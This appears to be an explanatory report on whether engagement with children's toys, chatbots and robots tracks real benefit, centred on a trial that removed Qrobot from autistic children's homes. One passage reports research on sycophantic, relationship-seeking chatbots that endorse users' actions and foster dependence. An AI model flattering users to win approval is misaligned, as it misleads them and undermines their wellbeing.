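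Engagement sometimes falls when quality does, but this can take years. Facebook switched off some of its defences against low-quality content for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from the filters for clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. People seem to tire of junk, which gives a company some reason to care about quality. But two years is a long time in childhood, and a child may outgrow a toy before poor quality hurts its sales.

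### A model of impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company that sincerely wants to make its users happy can hook them and do the same damage as a greedy one. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

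In their model, each user is two decision-makers in one. "System 1" is impulsive and takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. Applied to a child listening to a toy's stories, the model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of a story to system 2, while it is still interested.
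- W is the value of whatever the child would otherwise be doing.
- q is the chance, after each story, that system 2 still wants another.
- p is the story's "moreishness", the chance that it hooks system 1, so that the next story follows without any thought.

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) stories. Impulse then adds another p/(1 − p) stories, which are worth nothing to system 2 and use up time worth W each. So

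stories heard = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Because W is subtracted for every story, net value is measured against the alternative, just as benefit is Y₁ − Y₀.

Set q = 0.75, v = 2 and W = 1, so that the child really wants four stories. If the maker changes only the moreishness, this happens:

| Moreishness p | Stories heard | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
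| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The maker can see the middle column but not the last one. The middle column looks like steady success until p passes 0.8. Beyond that point, the user's system 2 judgment is that the session will do more harm than good, so the user doesn't start it. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to users suddenly going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the most engaging version always gives the user a net value of zero, the same as not using the product.

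Real changes tend to have both good and bad effects. Suppose that whatever makes children want another story also makes each story better, so that v = 2 + p. Net value then rises from 4 to 5 as the number of stories goes from four to five. After that, it falls, reaching zero at about 11.5 stories, where engagement is again highest. The invented toy example has the same rise and fall, but there the cause is lost family talk rather than impulse.

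Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the most engaging version of a product is not the most valuable one, the engaging version is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer with less valuable items. An AI tutor that spreads one clear explanation over six cheerful messages would be an example of the second.

Maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. In the model's analogy, such products are salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, rather than chips. But session length alone can't show which kind of product a company has.

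A break can help distinguish wanting more from impulse. People who still want more will carry on after it, while people acting on impulse will often leave. Coco's Videos came close to running this test. The children readily put the tablet away when the playlist ended, which suggests that impulse drove much of the autoplay viewing.

The model is probably too optimistic about small children. In the model, system 2 can predict how a session will go and avoid it if the prospect is bad, so net value never falls below zero. A five-year-old may not be able to do this. If she starts anyway with p = 0.9, she hears 13 stories on average, at a net value of −5. A parent can take over the role of system 2 by putting the toy away, but only if the parent notices the problem. "Value" in the model also means what the user would choose on reflection, so it excludes vocabulary and friendships unless the child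 cares about them.

### Measuring engagement and optimising for it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When nobody is trying to increase minutes, a long session with a toy is often a sign of good stories. But if a team keeps whichever version gets the most minutes, the toy will accumulate everything that adds minutes, including cliffhangers and autoplay as well as better stories. The team in the invented pilot learned something true by measuring minutes. If it then spends a year trying to increase them, it will push them past 25 while every test shows an improvement.

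Chatbots are especially prone to this gap between engagement and benefit because their makers train them on human approval. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically collect people's preferences after a single conversation, when relationship-seeking models seem most attractive. In their trial, a moderately relationship-seeking model, set at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, was the most engaging and also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future companionship. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and that models had become more relationship-seeking each year since 2023.

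Flattery can also raise engagement while reducing benefit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as higher quality and were more willing to use the model again, even though flattery made them less inclined to act considerately towards others. A child who has quarrelled with a friend may well prefer a chatbot that takes her side. If its maker trains it on her approval, it will learn to take her side more often.

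Optimising for minutes of use can also eliminate features that work. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center recommends AI help that fades as the child becomes more competent. A company that always picks the version children use longest would reject such a tutor.

### An unused product cannot help

The best defence of engagement is that children can't benefit from a product they don't use, and in the invented example B(0) is 0. The example also suggests that the first minutes matter most. At 4 minutes a day, one more minute adds about 0.9 points. At 16 minutes it adds 0.15, and at 64 minutes it subtracts about 0.2. If children are ignoring a product, getting them to use it may be the most helpful thing its designer can do.

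*Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese trial that seems to illustrate this problem well. The trial was meant to help 12- to 18-year-olds with symptoms of depression who were waiting to see a psychiatrist, a wait of eight months at one of the four hospitals involved. The researchers chose a chatbot called emol, partly for its engaging design, which included game elements and a friendly character named Roku. It offered eight weekly sessions based on acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of talking therapy. A comparison group would get only videos and written information.

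The team needed 60 participants. They invited 96 patients, of whom eight showed interest and three consented. None of the three produced usable data, and the trial ended early.

The reasons had little to do with using the chatbot. One girl panicked on the morning of her first online interview with the researchers, and her family cancelled. Another patient objected to keeping a diary. The researchers excluded the third, who had started medication elsewhere. The interviews and the diary were part of the study, not of emol. Participants had to attend weekly online assessments, where staff recorded their voices for analysis, and to write in the diary within two hours of waking, using a pencil that measured how hard they pressed. The comparison group, who were only going to watch videos, had to do this too, so these demands could have driven teenagers out of either group.

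It is less clear why 88 of the 96 never showed any interest. Fujita and colleagues suggest that families who already had a psychiatric appointment saw little point in an app. That would be a failure of engagement, and an important one for anyone who hopes chatbots will fill the gap in care. But the study itself may equally have put the families off. When a reviewer asked for interviews about why people had disengaged, Fujita, Yano and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* that they had not planned any. Because the study could not recruit these patients, it can't show whether teenagers would have kept using emol or whether emol would have helped them.

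The researchers sensibly planned to use emol's logs of usage time and completed sessions to check whether each participant had used it enough for it to have a chance of working. They would have tested whether it worked by comparing the two groups' scores on a depression questionnaire.

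## What happened when a popular robot was removed from autistic children's homes?

Autistic children whose families put away a much-used robot for eight weeks became more interested in other people, according to their guardians, and better at reading emotions. Children who kept the robot became less anxious but also less interested in other people, and they gave the robot a near-perfect usability score. These are the main results of *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng and colleagues' report on a withdrawal study, which removes a product from some users and measures what changes. The trial is small and has serious weaknesses. But all the families already had the robot and were randomly assigned to keep it or put it away, so differences between enthusiastic and indifferent families should mostly cancel out.

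### Qrobot and its users

Qrobot is a penguin-shaped desktop robot, sold as a consumer product with no therapy programme attached. Huang (2012) reports in *SIAT, Tencent release new entertainment robots* that the internet company Tencent and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology began the project in 2010. The first models came out in 2011, and a children's edition followed in November 2012. The robot has a screen of about 1.44 inches, a small camera, a loudspeaker and a touch sensor on its head. Children can call up stories and quizzes by voice. The apps also offer music and games, and in some activities the child names the feeling in a picture.

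Qrobot was designed more than a decade before toys like BubblePal, so the results may not apply to them. A toy that can chat about anything might hold a child's attention more firmly than Qrobot, or give better practice for talking to people.

Researchers who build robots for autistic children often describe them as scaffolds. A child can practise taking turns or naming feelings with a patient, predictable robot, without much stress, and later do the same with people. In *Beyond Usability* (2026), a second paper on the same trial, Meng, Long and colleagues report that, on this theory, they expected children who kept the robot to become more socially motivated, better at recognising emotions, more empathetic and less anxious. Only the prediction about anxiety came true. The failed predictions are mildly reassuring about bias, because researchers who unconsciously influence a trial tend to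 push it towards the results they expect. But the same paper also presents the trial as a test of whether a scaffold can turn into a substitute, which limits that reassurance.

The team recruited families in China through social media and community groups. The 40 children were 5 to 9 years old, had a clinical diagnosis of autism, and had used Qrobot for no more than three months. After the first round of measurements, a computer randomly assigned 20 children to keep the robot and 20 to have it removed. Families who kept it carried on as usual. Of the 19 guardians in this group who finished the study, 16 said the child used the robot daily or almost daily, and the other three said four or five times a week.

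The other families stored the robot out of the child's sight and reach, and could bring it back after the final measurements. All 18 guardians in this group who completed the trial said the child had no access to the robot during the eight weeks.

### What the researchers measured

The team took measurements on days 0, 28 and 56. Guardians, mostly parents, filled in three questionnaires. The Social Motivation Scale has 20 items on how much a child seeks out, keeps up and enjoys contact with people. The Basic Empathy Scale covers both understanding and sharing other people's feelings. The third, SCARED, asks about signs of anxiety. It has 41 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 82 (*A Pilot Feasibility Study of an Intensive Summer Day Camp Intervention*). *Enhancing Teaching Recovery Techniques (TRT) with Parenting Skills*, a trial with Syrian refugee families in Lebanon, gives 25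 as a suggested clinical cut-off. Average SCARED scores in both groups of the robot trial were above 25 at every visit.

The children also took the child version of Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of emotion recognition. *The Cambridge Mindreading Face-Voice Battery for Children (CAM-C)* describes it as 28 photographs of the eye region of a face, each surrounded by four words. The child picks the word that best fits what the person is thinking or feeling, so a child who guessed every time would score about 7.

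The children also reported their anxiety and low mood on a questionnaire called RCADS. A researcher read the items aloud, from a script, to 28 of the 40 children. Meng and colleagues treat these answers as exploratory because many children were so young. The children who still had Qrobot completed the System Usability Scale on day 56.

Meng and colleagues count three of these measures (social motivation, empathy and the eyes test) as transfer outcomes, because they concern people and not the robot.

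### The results

The mean usability score was 98.16, and the other averages are below. Higher scores are better for the first three measures, and lower is better for anxiety.

| Measure | Kept robot: day 0 | Day 28 | Day 56 | Robot removed: day 0 | Day 28 | Day 56 | Effect size d, day 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (guardian) | 35.10 | 32.32 | 30.21 | 32.80 | 35.67 | 41.17 | −1.75 |
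| Emotion recognition (child's eyes test) | 13.80 | 13.63 | 13.26 | 13.75 | 14.89 | 16.61 | −1.08 |
| Empathy (guardian) | 37.40 | 36.16 | 34.89 | 34.80 | 37.33 | 40.61 | −0.90 |
| Anxiety (guardian) | 37.80 | 35.37 | 32.58 | 40.35 | 39.06 | 40.17 | −0.92 |
| Anxiety and low mood (child) | 63.95 | 45.58 | 40.21 | 69.20 | 67.72 | 68.83 | −2.30 |

The last column makes the sizes of the differences comparable across questionnaires with different scales. The effect size d divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual children within a group differ from one another:

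d = (average with robot − average without robot) / standard deviation.

For social motivation on day 56, this gives (30.21 − 41.17)/6.26 = −1.75. The minus sign means that the group with the robot scored lower, which is bad for social motivation and good for anxiety. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about an 89% chance that a randomly chosen child without the robot would have a higher social motivation score than a randomly chosen child who kept it. With no difference between the groups, the chance would be 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.51 to −0.99, and even −0.99 corresponds to about a 76% chance.

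These effect sizes compare the groups only on the last day and ignore where they started. The children who lost the robot were already 2.55 points more anxious on day 0, by their guardians' ratings, which accounts for a third of the 7.59-point gap on day 56. The starting gap in social motivation was in the opposite direction, so the last-day comparison understates how far the groups moved apart. Meng and colleagues' main analysis accounts for these starting differences by following each child over time. They estimate that keeping the robot lowered guardian-rated anxiety by 6.5 points and social motivation by 13.4 points, relative to removing it. Every difference in the table remained statistically significant after the team corrected for testing several outcomes.

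### Handoff and siloing

The researchers also conducted 74 interviews in total with guardians, on days 28 and 56. They call it "handoff" when a child's social behavior moves from the robot to people, and "siloing" when it stays between the child and the robot.

The handoff stories came from homes without the robot. In the third week, a five-year-old boy began to fetch a picture book, sit down beside his parents and say "Mommy, read." He also watched other children at the playground and sometimes tried to join in. A nine-year-old girl saw that her mother had a headache, covered her with a small blanket and told her to rest. In *Beyond Usability*, another guardian describes a child who had usually gestured for things and started to ask for them in words.

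In homes that kept Qrobot, a six-year-old boy retreated to a corner with it when guests came, without greeting them or showing them what he had learned. A nine-year-old could answer the robot's questions about emotions correctly, but often seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. One family tried to use the robot to help their son play with another child, but the effect did not last after the other child left.

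Stories like the one about the blanket are useful because they are specific. A hopeful parent can easily give a higher rating on a questionnaire, but has to remember or invent a particular event to tell such a story. Meng and colleagues also looked for families that did not fit the pattern, such as those whose child turned to another screen after the robot was removed, and kept them in the analysis.

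The siloing stories don't show a decline, however. The mother of the boy in the corner said that he "still" retreats there, which suggests that he did so before the trial too. Her account is consistent with the robot failing to make him more sociable, but the questionnaires indicate that children with the robot became less sociable. The interview questions may also have influenced the later ratings. On day 28, researchers asked guardians for examples of the child starting conversations, greeting family members or comforting someone. Guardians rated similar behavior on day 56, so they had four weeks to look out for it.

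### Could guardians' expectations explain the results?

The guardians inevitably knew whether their child still had the robot. Those who had just put it away may have watched more closely for signs that their child was turning to them, and so reported more such signs.

Expectations can shift ratings of autistic children. *The effect of oxytocin nasal spray on social interaction in young children* describes a trial whose main outcome was a caregiver's rating of the child's social responsiveness. All 87 children first received a placebo spray for three weeks, and placebo effects were evident during that time.

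General optimism doesn't explain the robot trial's results very well, though. If guardians had wanted to report that removing the robot helped, they could have lowered their anxiety ratings too, but those ratings barely moved (40.35 to 40.17). Guardians who kept the robot reported that their children were calmer but also less sociable, which is odd if they simply approved or disapproved of the robot. To produce these results, guardians would have needed a more specific belief, that robots calm children but isolate them. Some parents may well believe that, and the researchers' questions could have encouraged it, so the ratings may still reflect what guardians expected.

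Meng and colleagues' main answer to the concern about guardians' hopes is the eyes test, which the children took themselves and researchers scored, so those hopes could not affect the result directly. This test also favoured removal, with an effect size of −1.08. On day 56, children whose robot had been removed got about 17 of the 28 pictures right, compared with 13 for children who had kept it. Both groups took the test three times, so any benefit from repeating it should not have favoured one group. Scores stayed flat among the children who kept the robot, even though some of Qrobot's activities involve naming feelings in pictures, which if anything gave them extra practice at something like the test.

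This is the trial's best evidence of a real effect on the children. But the test measures whether a child can match a word to a photograph. The boy who ignored his crying sister could do that kind of task too, so a better score doesn't show that a child would comfort a relative. A researcher who knows which group a child is in could also give small hints while helping a five-year-old with the words.

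The test is also rather unreliable. *The Cambridge Mindreading Face-Voice Battery for Children* reports that when 21 autistic children took it twice, 10 to 15 weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. *A Comparison of Children's Ability to Read Children's and Adults' Mental States* reports a test-retest reliability of only 0.288 in a group of older children. This kind of random error usually hides a difference between groups and seldom creates one, so it is not a reason to dismiss the result.

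The robot trial seems to have strangely little random error. The confidence interval for the eyes test implies that individual children's changes from day 0 to day 56 varied around their group's average change with a standard deviation of about 1.3 pictures. With a correlation of 0.64 between visits, the standard deviation should be about 2.8. The difference between the groups would still be significant with the larger figure, but scores this steady are surprising in children aged 5 to 9, and someone should check them against the raw data.

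### What else changed when the robot went away

After the robot was removed, families filled the time with other activities. Eleven of the 18 guardians in the removal group said that they led more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors. Nine said that the child spent more time with a tablet or television, so at least two guardians reported both.

The extra attention from adults could explain much of the gain in social motivation. A boy may ask his mother to read because she has been reading to him every evening since the robot was removed. Meng and colleagues raise this explanation themselves, but argue that it is also part of what they wanted to study, since a robot at home affects how everyone there spends their time.

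Both points seem right, but they matter for different decisions. The robot's benefit depends on how the child would fare without it, including any reading that would take its place. If parents reliably read more when there is no robot, the lost reading counts against having one. But a parent who already owns a Qrobot could also keep it and read more anyway. The trial did not include any families who were told to do this, so we can't tell from it whether they would have got the same social gains along with the lower anxiety.

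Every child in the trial had used Qrobot before it began. The trial therefore measured what happens when a family removes a familiar robot, which may differ from what happens when a family never buys one. A third group of autistic children who had never owned the robot would have helped to explain why social motivation rose in the children who lost it. If social motivation had risen similarly in the third group, this would suggest that Qrobot had been holding its users back. If it had stayed flat, it would be more likely that the children who lost the robot were responding to the removal itself and the burst of parental attention that came with it.

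The figures are compatible with a rebound. Children who kept the robot lost 4.9 points of social motivation in eight weeks. If they had been losing points at that rate for the previous three months, they would have lost about 8 before the trial started, which is close to the 8.4 points that the children without the robot gained. But nobody measured the children before they got the robot, and some had owned it for less than three months, so the match may be a coincidence.

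The groups also differed by chance at the start. Autism histories averaged 20.8 months in the removal group and 15.2 months in the other group. Children in the removal group may therefore have already received more help and been readier to turn to people once the robot was gone. But Meng and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they adjusted for autism history and age.

That answer is weaker than it sounds. They describe adding the two variables to their model as covariates, and a covariate added in the ordinary way shifts a child's predicted score by the same amount at all three visits. It can account for children with longer autism histories being more sociable throughout, but it can't account for the actual worry, that they improved faster. The adjusted estimates of change would therefore have been almost the same whether or not the worry was justified. A better check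 would have let the effect of autism history vary between visits.

### What the trial can show about engagement

Qrobot does not log its use, so the evidence of high engagement comes from guardians. They described the robot as a preferred companion that had become part of the daily routine, and one mother said her son spent a lot of time with it every day. These accounts show that the robot was used, but they are too imprecise to compare a child who used it for ten minutes a day with one who used it for two hours.

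The trial compared having a robot with not having one. It did not compare more engagement with less, which limits what the title *Engagement Is Not Transfer* can mean. Children used the robot regularly and found it easy to use, while their guardians saw the children's social motivation fall. If the social measurements are sound, this one example is enough to show that good usability scores do not guarantee social gains. But it can't show that children would have done better with a robot that was less engaging or harder to use.

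The usability scores have a similar limit. Only children who kept the robot gave them, and only on the last day. This is not really a flaw in the comparison, since the other children had gone eight weeks without the robot. But nearly all the scores were close to 100, so they varied too little to show whether children who found the robot easier to use gained more or less from it.

### How large is the effect?

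Effects as large as −1.75 are unusual over eight weeks without therapy. With 19 children in one group and 18 in the other, a difference must reach about 0.67 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were a modest 0.3, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect it, and any statistically significant result would overstate it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a result this far from zero, but the true effect could easily be much smaller than the estimate.

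The two papers also report different figures for the trial's biggest social result. *Beyond Usability* gives the average social motivation score without the robot on day 56 as 37.22, while *Engagement Is Not Transfer* gives it as 41.17. With the lower figure, the children gained 4.4 points instead of 8.4, and the effect size shrinks from −1.75 to about −1.31. Neither figure looks like a simple typing error, because each paper's test statistic is consistent with the average it reports.

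*Beyond Usability* and *Engagement Is Not Transfer* clearly describe the same children, since the ages and autism histories listed for each child in the first paper produce exactly the group averages in the second. But *Beyond Usability* reports that 44 children enrolled and 40 finished, 21 of them without the robot, while *Engagement Is Not Transfer* reports that 40 enrolled and 37 had usable data at the end, 18 of them without the robot. The test statistics in both papers are consistent with 18 children in the group without the robot.

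There is also some doubt about the questionnaire, because *Beyond Usability* cites a 1995 paper about the Sport Motivation Scale as its source for the Social Motivation Scale, which has the same initials. This is probably a slip in the reference list, since both papers describe a measure of social contact. But the citation makes it hard to look up the scale and judge what a gain of 4 or 8 points would mean in a child's life. A gain of 8.4 points over 20 items averages about 0.4 points per item.

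None of this reverses the direction of the result, which is better supported than its size. Both papers report that social motivation was higher without the robot, and they give identical day-56 averages for the eyes test.

### The "comfort trap"

Meng and colleagues propose a mechanism they call a comfort trap. Qrobot is calming because it responds predictably, makes few demands and is always available. But a child who spends time with it also has less need to practise the harder parts of dealing with people, such as waiting, negotiating and coping with unexpected behaviour. The same features would therefore explain both the lower anxiety and the lower social motivation.

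The idea is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The researchers did not measure how well children tolerated uncertainty, how much time they spent with people, or how often a parent joined in with the robot. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and present the trap as an interpretation.

If time with the robot simply replaced time with people, the social results would be much the same, even if the robot gave no comfort at all. If the comfort trap is the explanation, the children whom the robot calmed most should also have lost the most interest in people. The averages for the two groups can't show whether this happened, because the children who became calmer may not be the ones who became less sociable. Within the group that kept the robot, the team could compare each child's change in anxiety with their change in social motivation, although 19 children would give only a rough answer.

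The explanations also point to different remedies. If the problem is lost time, a parent could limit the robot to half an hour a day. But if the robot makes human company seem too demanding, half an hour might still be harmful, and it would make more sense to change what the robot does. Meng and colleagues suggest, for example, having it send the child to a parent at the end of each activity.

### How much is the anxiety relief worth?

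Anxiety is common in autistic children, so relieving it matters even if nothing else improves. One mother said her five-year-old used to cry and scream for over half an hour when he was upset, and now calmed down in about 20 minutes. For a family that goes through this several times a week, that is a real improvement.

Guardian-rated anxiety fell by 5.2 points. *Tele-SPACE* reports on a group treatment for childhood anxiety that works through parents over video. Mothers' ratings on the same questionnaire fell by 8.4 points after that treatment, from 31.15 to 22.72. The fall with the robot, a consumer gadget the families already owned, was about three-fifths as large. But the children with the robot still averaged 32.58 at the end, well above the cut-off of 25.

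The children's own reports are even stronger evidence for Qrobot. Their scores, the trial's only measure of how children said they felt, improved by nearly 24 points with the robot and by less than one point without it. Someone who cares most about how the children felt could reasonably conclude that they were better off keeping the robot. Young children's ratings are unreliable, but when Meng and colleagues looked only at those aged 7 and over, the difference was still about 21 points.

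Guardians knew which group they were in, and if that casts doubt on the social results, it also casts doubt on the anxiety results. The evidence on anxiety is arguably weaker, because it comes entirely from guardians' and children's reports, with no test like the eyes test.

The timing is also puzzling. The children who kept the robot went on using it as before, yet their self-reported anxiety and low mood fell by 18 points in the four weeks after day 0. If Qrobot had been calming the children who lost it, taking it away should have made them more anxious, but their scores did not change. One mother said that her child asked where the robot was a few times and got used to its absence in about a week.

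The calming effect may build up over months and last after the robot is removed, in which case the children who lost it would have kept whatever relief they had already gained. The trial did not test this, because it ended without removing the robot from any of the children who had become calmer over the eight weeks.

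## Do other robot trials find the same gap?

Other trials have not found that robots make autistic children less sociable. In most of them, children who trained with a robot did as well socially as children in ordinary therapy, or better. One pair of trials did find a gap between engagement and benefit, though a milder one than with Qrobot. Children took more interest in therapy when a robot was there but did not learn more. In nearly all of these trials, a therapist or parent was also beside the child, which may be why the results differ from Qrobot's.

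### More interest, same learning

David, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*, report two randomised trials that compared robot-assisted therapy with conventional therapy. Both trials targeted imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (sharing attention with someone, such as by looking where they look). In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years came to a clinic for 12 sessions, two a week. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 years had five sessions with simpler equipment, suitable for schools or homes. The robot and conventional groups had equivalent outcomes in both trials, though the robot group in the clinic trial was significantly more engaged.

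The paper's abstract does not name the measure of engagement. In *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, a summary for journalists, Byford describes the children as "less likely to lose interest in the training". That sounds like attention during a session, which should be more likely to track learning than logged minutes or any other kind of engagement.

A clinic that chose between the two therapies by watching which one held children's attention would have picked the robot and expected better results, but the results would have been the same. This is evidence against using engagement as a proxy for benefit, but not evidence of harm, because the children with the robot learned as much as the others and seem to have enjoyed it more.

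Engagement may still help children learn. The number of sessions was fixed, so a child who loved the robot could not get more practice by asking to come back. Over a year of ordinary therapy, where families can drop out, keener children might well attend more sessions and learn more.

The trials were also too small to rule out a modest advantage. If the 69 children were split about evenly, a simple comparison of final scores would have a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation in either direction.

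The robot may also be a slightly worse teacher than a person, with children's extra interest in it making up for the difference. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* describes an older study of five children that gives this explanation some support. The children performed about equally well with both partners, but the robot had to give more prompts than the human did. If so, engagement does help when other things are equal, but it still can't be used to choose between a robot and a therapist, because they don't teach equally well.

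Neither trial compared the robot with no treatment. Four-year-olds get better at taking turns over six weeks anyway, so some or all of the improvement in both groups could have come from growing up. The trials show that the robot adds about as much as conventional therapy does, but other research is needed to measure how much that is.

Even with equal outcomes, a robot could be worth having if it saved therapists' time. HealthDay (2026) quotes David and colleagues on "reducing the human workload that traditional therapies impose". But a therapist supervised the robot sessions, so the time saved depends on how closely the therapist has to watch.

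Earlier laboratory studies found much the same gap within a single session. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* describes one in which 30 autistic children did a joint attention task with either a robot or a human, and looked longer at the robot but did no better at the task. In *Interaction With Social Robots*, 15 autistic and 15 typically developing children watched videos of a robot or a person directing their attention to an object. Both groups took more interest in the robot's face than in the person's, and spent a smaller share of the time looking at the object when the robot was directing them. They could still follow the robot's direction, but interest in its face can work against a lesson that requires children to look at something else.

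### Gains that showed up away from the robot

The best evidence in favour of robots comes from *Enhancing theory of mind in autism through humanoid robot interaction*, a 2025 trial by Davide Ghiglino and colleagues in Genoa. In the trial, 32 autistic children with an average age of 7.5 practised social role-plays with the humanoid robot iCub. Their theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, improved significantly after training with the robot, but not after standard therapy.

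ISRCTN's *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes two clinically supervised 45-minute sessions a week, in which children acted out scenes such as ordering at a café. Each child had both kinds of therapy, some starting with the robot and some with standard therapy. The outcome was a score on NEPSY-II, a standard set of tests for children, and the assessors did not know which training a child had received. Parents' hopes therefore could not have produced this result, though they might explain the ratings in the Qrobot trial.

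The team also had a trained clinician copy the robot's behaviour. Children did not improve with the clinician, so the role-plays alone can't explain the gains. An obvious possible explanation is the robot's ability to hold a child's interest, so engagement may have produced the benefit here. Checking this would require measuring each child's engagement to see whether the most engaged children gained most, but the registry lists no outcomes besides the NEPSY-II score.

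Two features of the trial make the result less certain. The break between the two therapies lasted only a week or two, which is too short for children to forget what they had learned. A child who had already gained from iCub would have less left to gain from standard therapy, which would make standard therapy look weaker than it is. Comparing only the first therapy each child received avoids this problem, but leaves about 16 children in each group. The team registered the trial in May 2025, about 17 months after enrolling the last child, so the registration can't show that they chose the outcome in advance.

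iCub is a research robot that no family will buy. Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *Sally and… Cozmo?*, tried the same approach with Cozmo, a toy robot from the shops. Fourteen autistic children used it for false-belief tasks, with a therapist controlling the robot. In the best known of these tasks, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children gained more on NEPSY-II's tests of theory of mind and emotion recognition with Cozmo than with standard therapy alone. (The registry entry counts 46 children where the iCub paper has 32. The difference is exactly 14, so the entry may cover both studies.)

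A pilot with 14 children is weak evidence, but it suggests that Qrobot's poor social results are not simply due to its being a consumer gadget. However, questions about what someone believes are close to what the children had been practising, and a child can answer them correctly and still not follow an argument in the playground.

### A month at home with a robot

Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues tested a robot in children's homes in *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (2018), several years before the two Genoa studies, which did not put robots in homes. Twelve autistic children aged 6 to 12 had an early prototype of Jibo, a small tabletop robot that turns its head and body, for 30 days. Each day, for up to 30 minutes, the robot told a story and then ran games on a touch screen for the child and a caregiver, usually the mother.

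Engagement held up well over the month, with sessions averaging 27 minutes at the start and 25 at the end, close to the time limit. The children also got better at the games, and all of them reached the hardest level of one game, House. A company would probably have stopped measuring there, but the researchers also tested joint attention with the robot absent. An adult played with the child and worked six prompts into the play, such as calling the child's name or looking at something to see whether the child would look too.

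Nine children had usable scores at all four tests:

| When | Average joint attention score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.89 |
| The day it arrived | 15.67 |
| Its last day | 20.89 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.22 |

The study had no control group, but the month before the robot arrived provides a partial comparison. The children were growing up and going to their usual therapies in that month too, and their scores did not rise. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that practice at the test could also have raised the scores. But if practice were the only cause, scores should not have fallen the fourth time the children took the test.

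The size of the gain is less certain. Scores happened to be lowest on the day the robot arrived, so the rise is 5.2 points when measured from that day and 4.6 when measured from the average of the first two tests. A month after the robot left, about half of the 5.2-point gain had disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant. *The use of social robots with children and young people*, a systematic review, rates the study's quality as weak.

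Scassellati and colleagues speculate that engagement was crucial to the children's progress, which is plausible because a bored child would have missed the practice. But each family also spent more than ten hours on the games over the month, with a parent and child sitting side by side and explaining things to each other. The study can't separate the robot's contribution from the parent's, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the robot's.

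Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, in *Robots for Autism Therapy*, reviewed 304 studies from 2001 to 2024 and concluded that evidence that benefits last and carry over to other settings is still limited.

### A robot that gets parents and children talking

Huili Chen and colleagues (2025) built a home robot to improve conversation between a parent and child reading together. Their data page, *Data from: Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025), covers 71 parent-child pairs who finished the study. The trial was not about autism. Families did six reading sessions, with assessments before and after, and each family had one of three versions of the robot. One version just listened, another joined in using the same strategy every time, and the third joined in but switched between strategies.

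The study measured how long parent and child conversed, how many turns they took, and how much of their speech was conversation rather than reading aloud. Families had better conversations when the robot took an active part. The fixed strategy worked better when the parent was a native English speaker, and switching worked better when the parent was not. This last finding needs replication, because dividing 71 families by three robots and two language groups leaves about 12 families in each combination.

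This is a direct answer to the fear that a talking robot must crowd out the parent, as some tablet games do. The measure is also unusually well chosen, since a robot that did too much of the talking would have scored badly. But every family had a robot, so the trial shows that a robot that joins in is better than one that sits there, but not whether either is better than a book alone. The abstract also does not separate talk with the robot present from talk without it, so families may have gone back to their old habits once it was gone.

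### Why did Qrobot turn out differently?

The trials differ in who took part, how freely the child could use the robot, and what the researchers compared it with.

| Robot | Who took part with the child | Use | Comparison | Social result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic therapy robot | Therapist | 12 set sessions | Conventional therapy | Equal |
| iCub | Clinician | Set role-plays | Standard therapy, or a clinician copying the robot | Better |
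| Cozmo | Therapist | Set tasks | Standard therapy | Better |
| Jibo prototype | Caregiver | Set games, up to 30 minutes a day | The same children beforehand | Better, then about half lost |
| Reading robot | Parent | Six reading sessions | A robot that only listened | Better |
| Qrobot | Nobody in particular | As the family liked | Robot put away | Worse |

Testing children with the robot they had practised with does not explain most of the better results. The assessments with iCub and Jibo took place away from the robot, and the reading study measured how parents and children talked to each other. David and colleagues do not say in their abstract whether children showed their new skills to a person or to the robot, but their trials found no advantage to explain.

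The presence of another person seems more important. The Jibo prototype led families to spend half an hour a day on a shared activity. In the Qrobot trial, many parents started reading and playing more with their child because the robot was gone. Children became more sociable in both cases. Perhaps the time with a parent helped, and the robot's effect depended on whether it encouraged parents to spend time with their child or excused them from it.

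The iCub trial does not fit this explanation well. Children in that trial did not improve with a clinician who gave them the same role-plays and full attention, so human company was not enough. But an hour with a clinician may not have the same effect as an hour with a parent, and the human-led sessions may have been dull because the clinician was imitating a robot.

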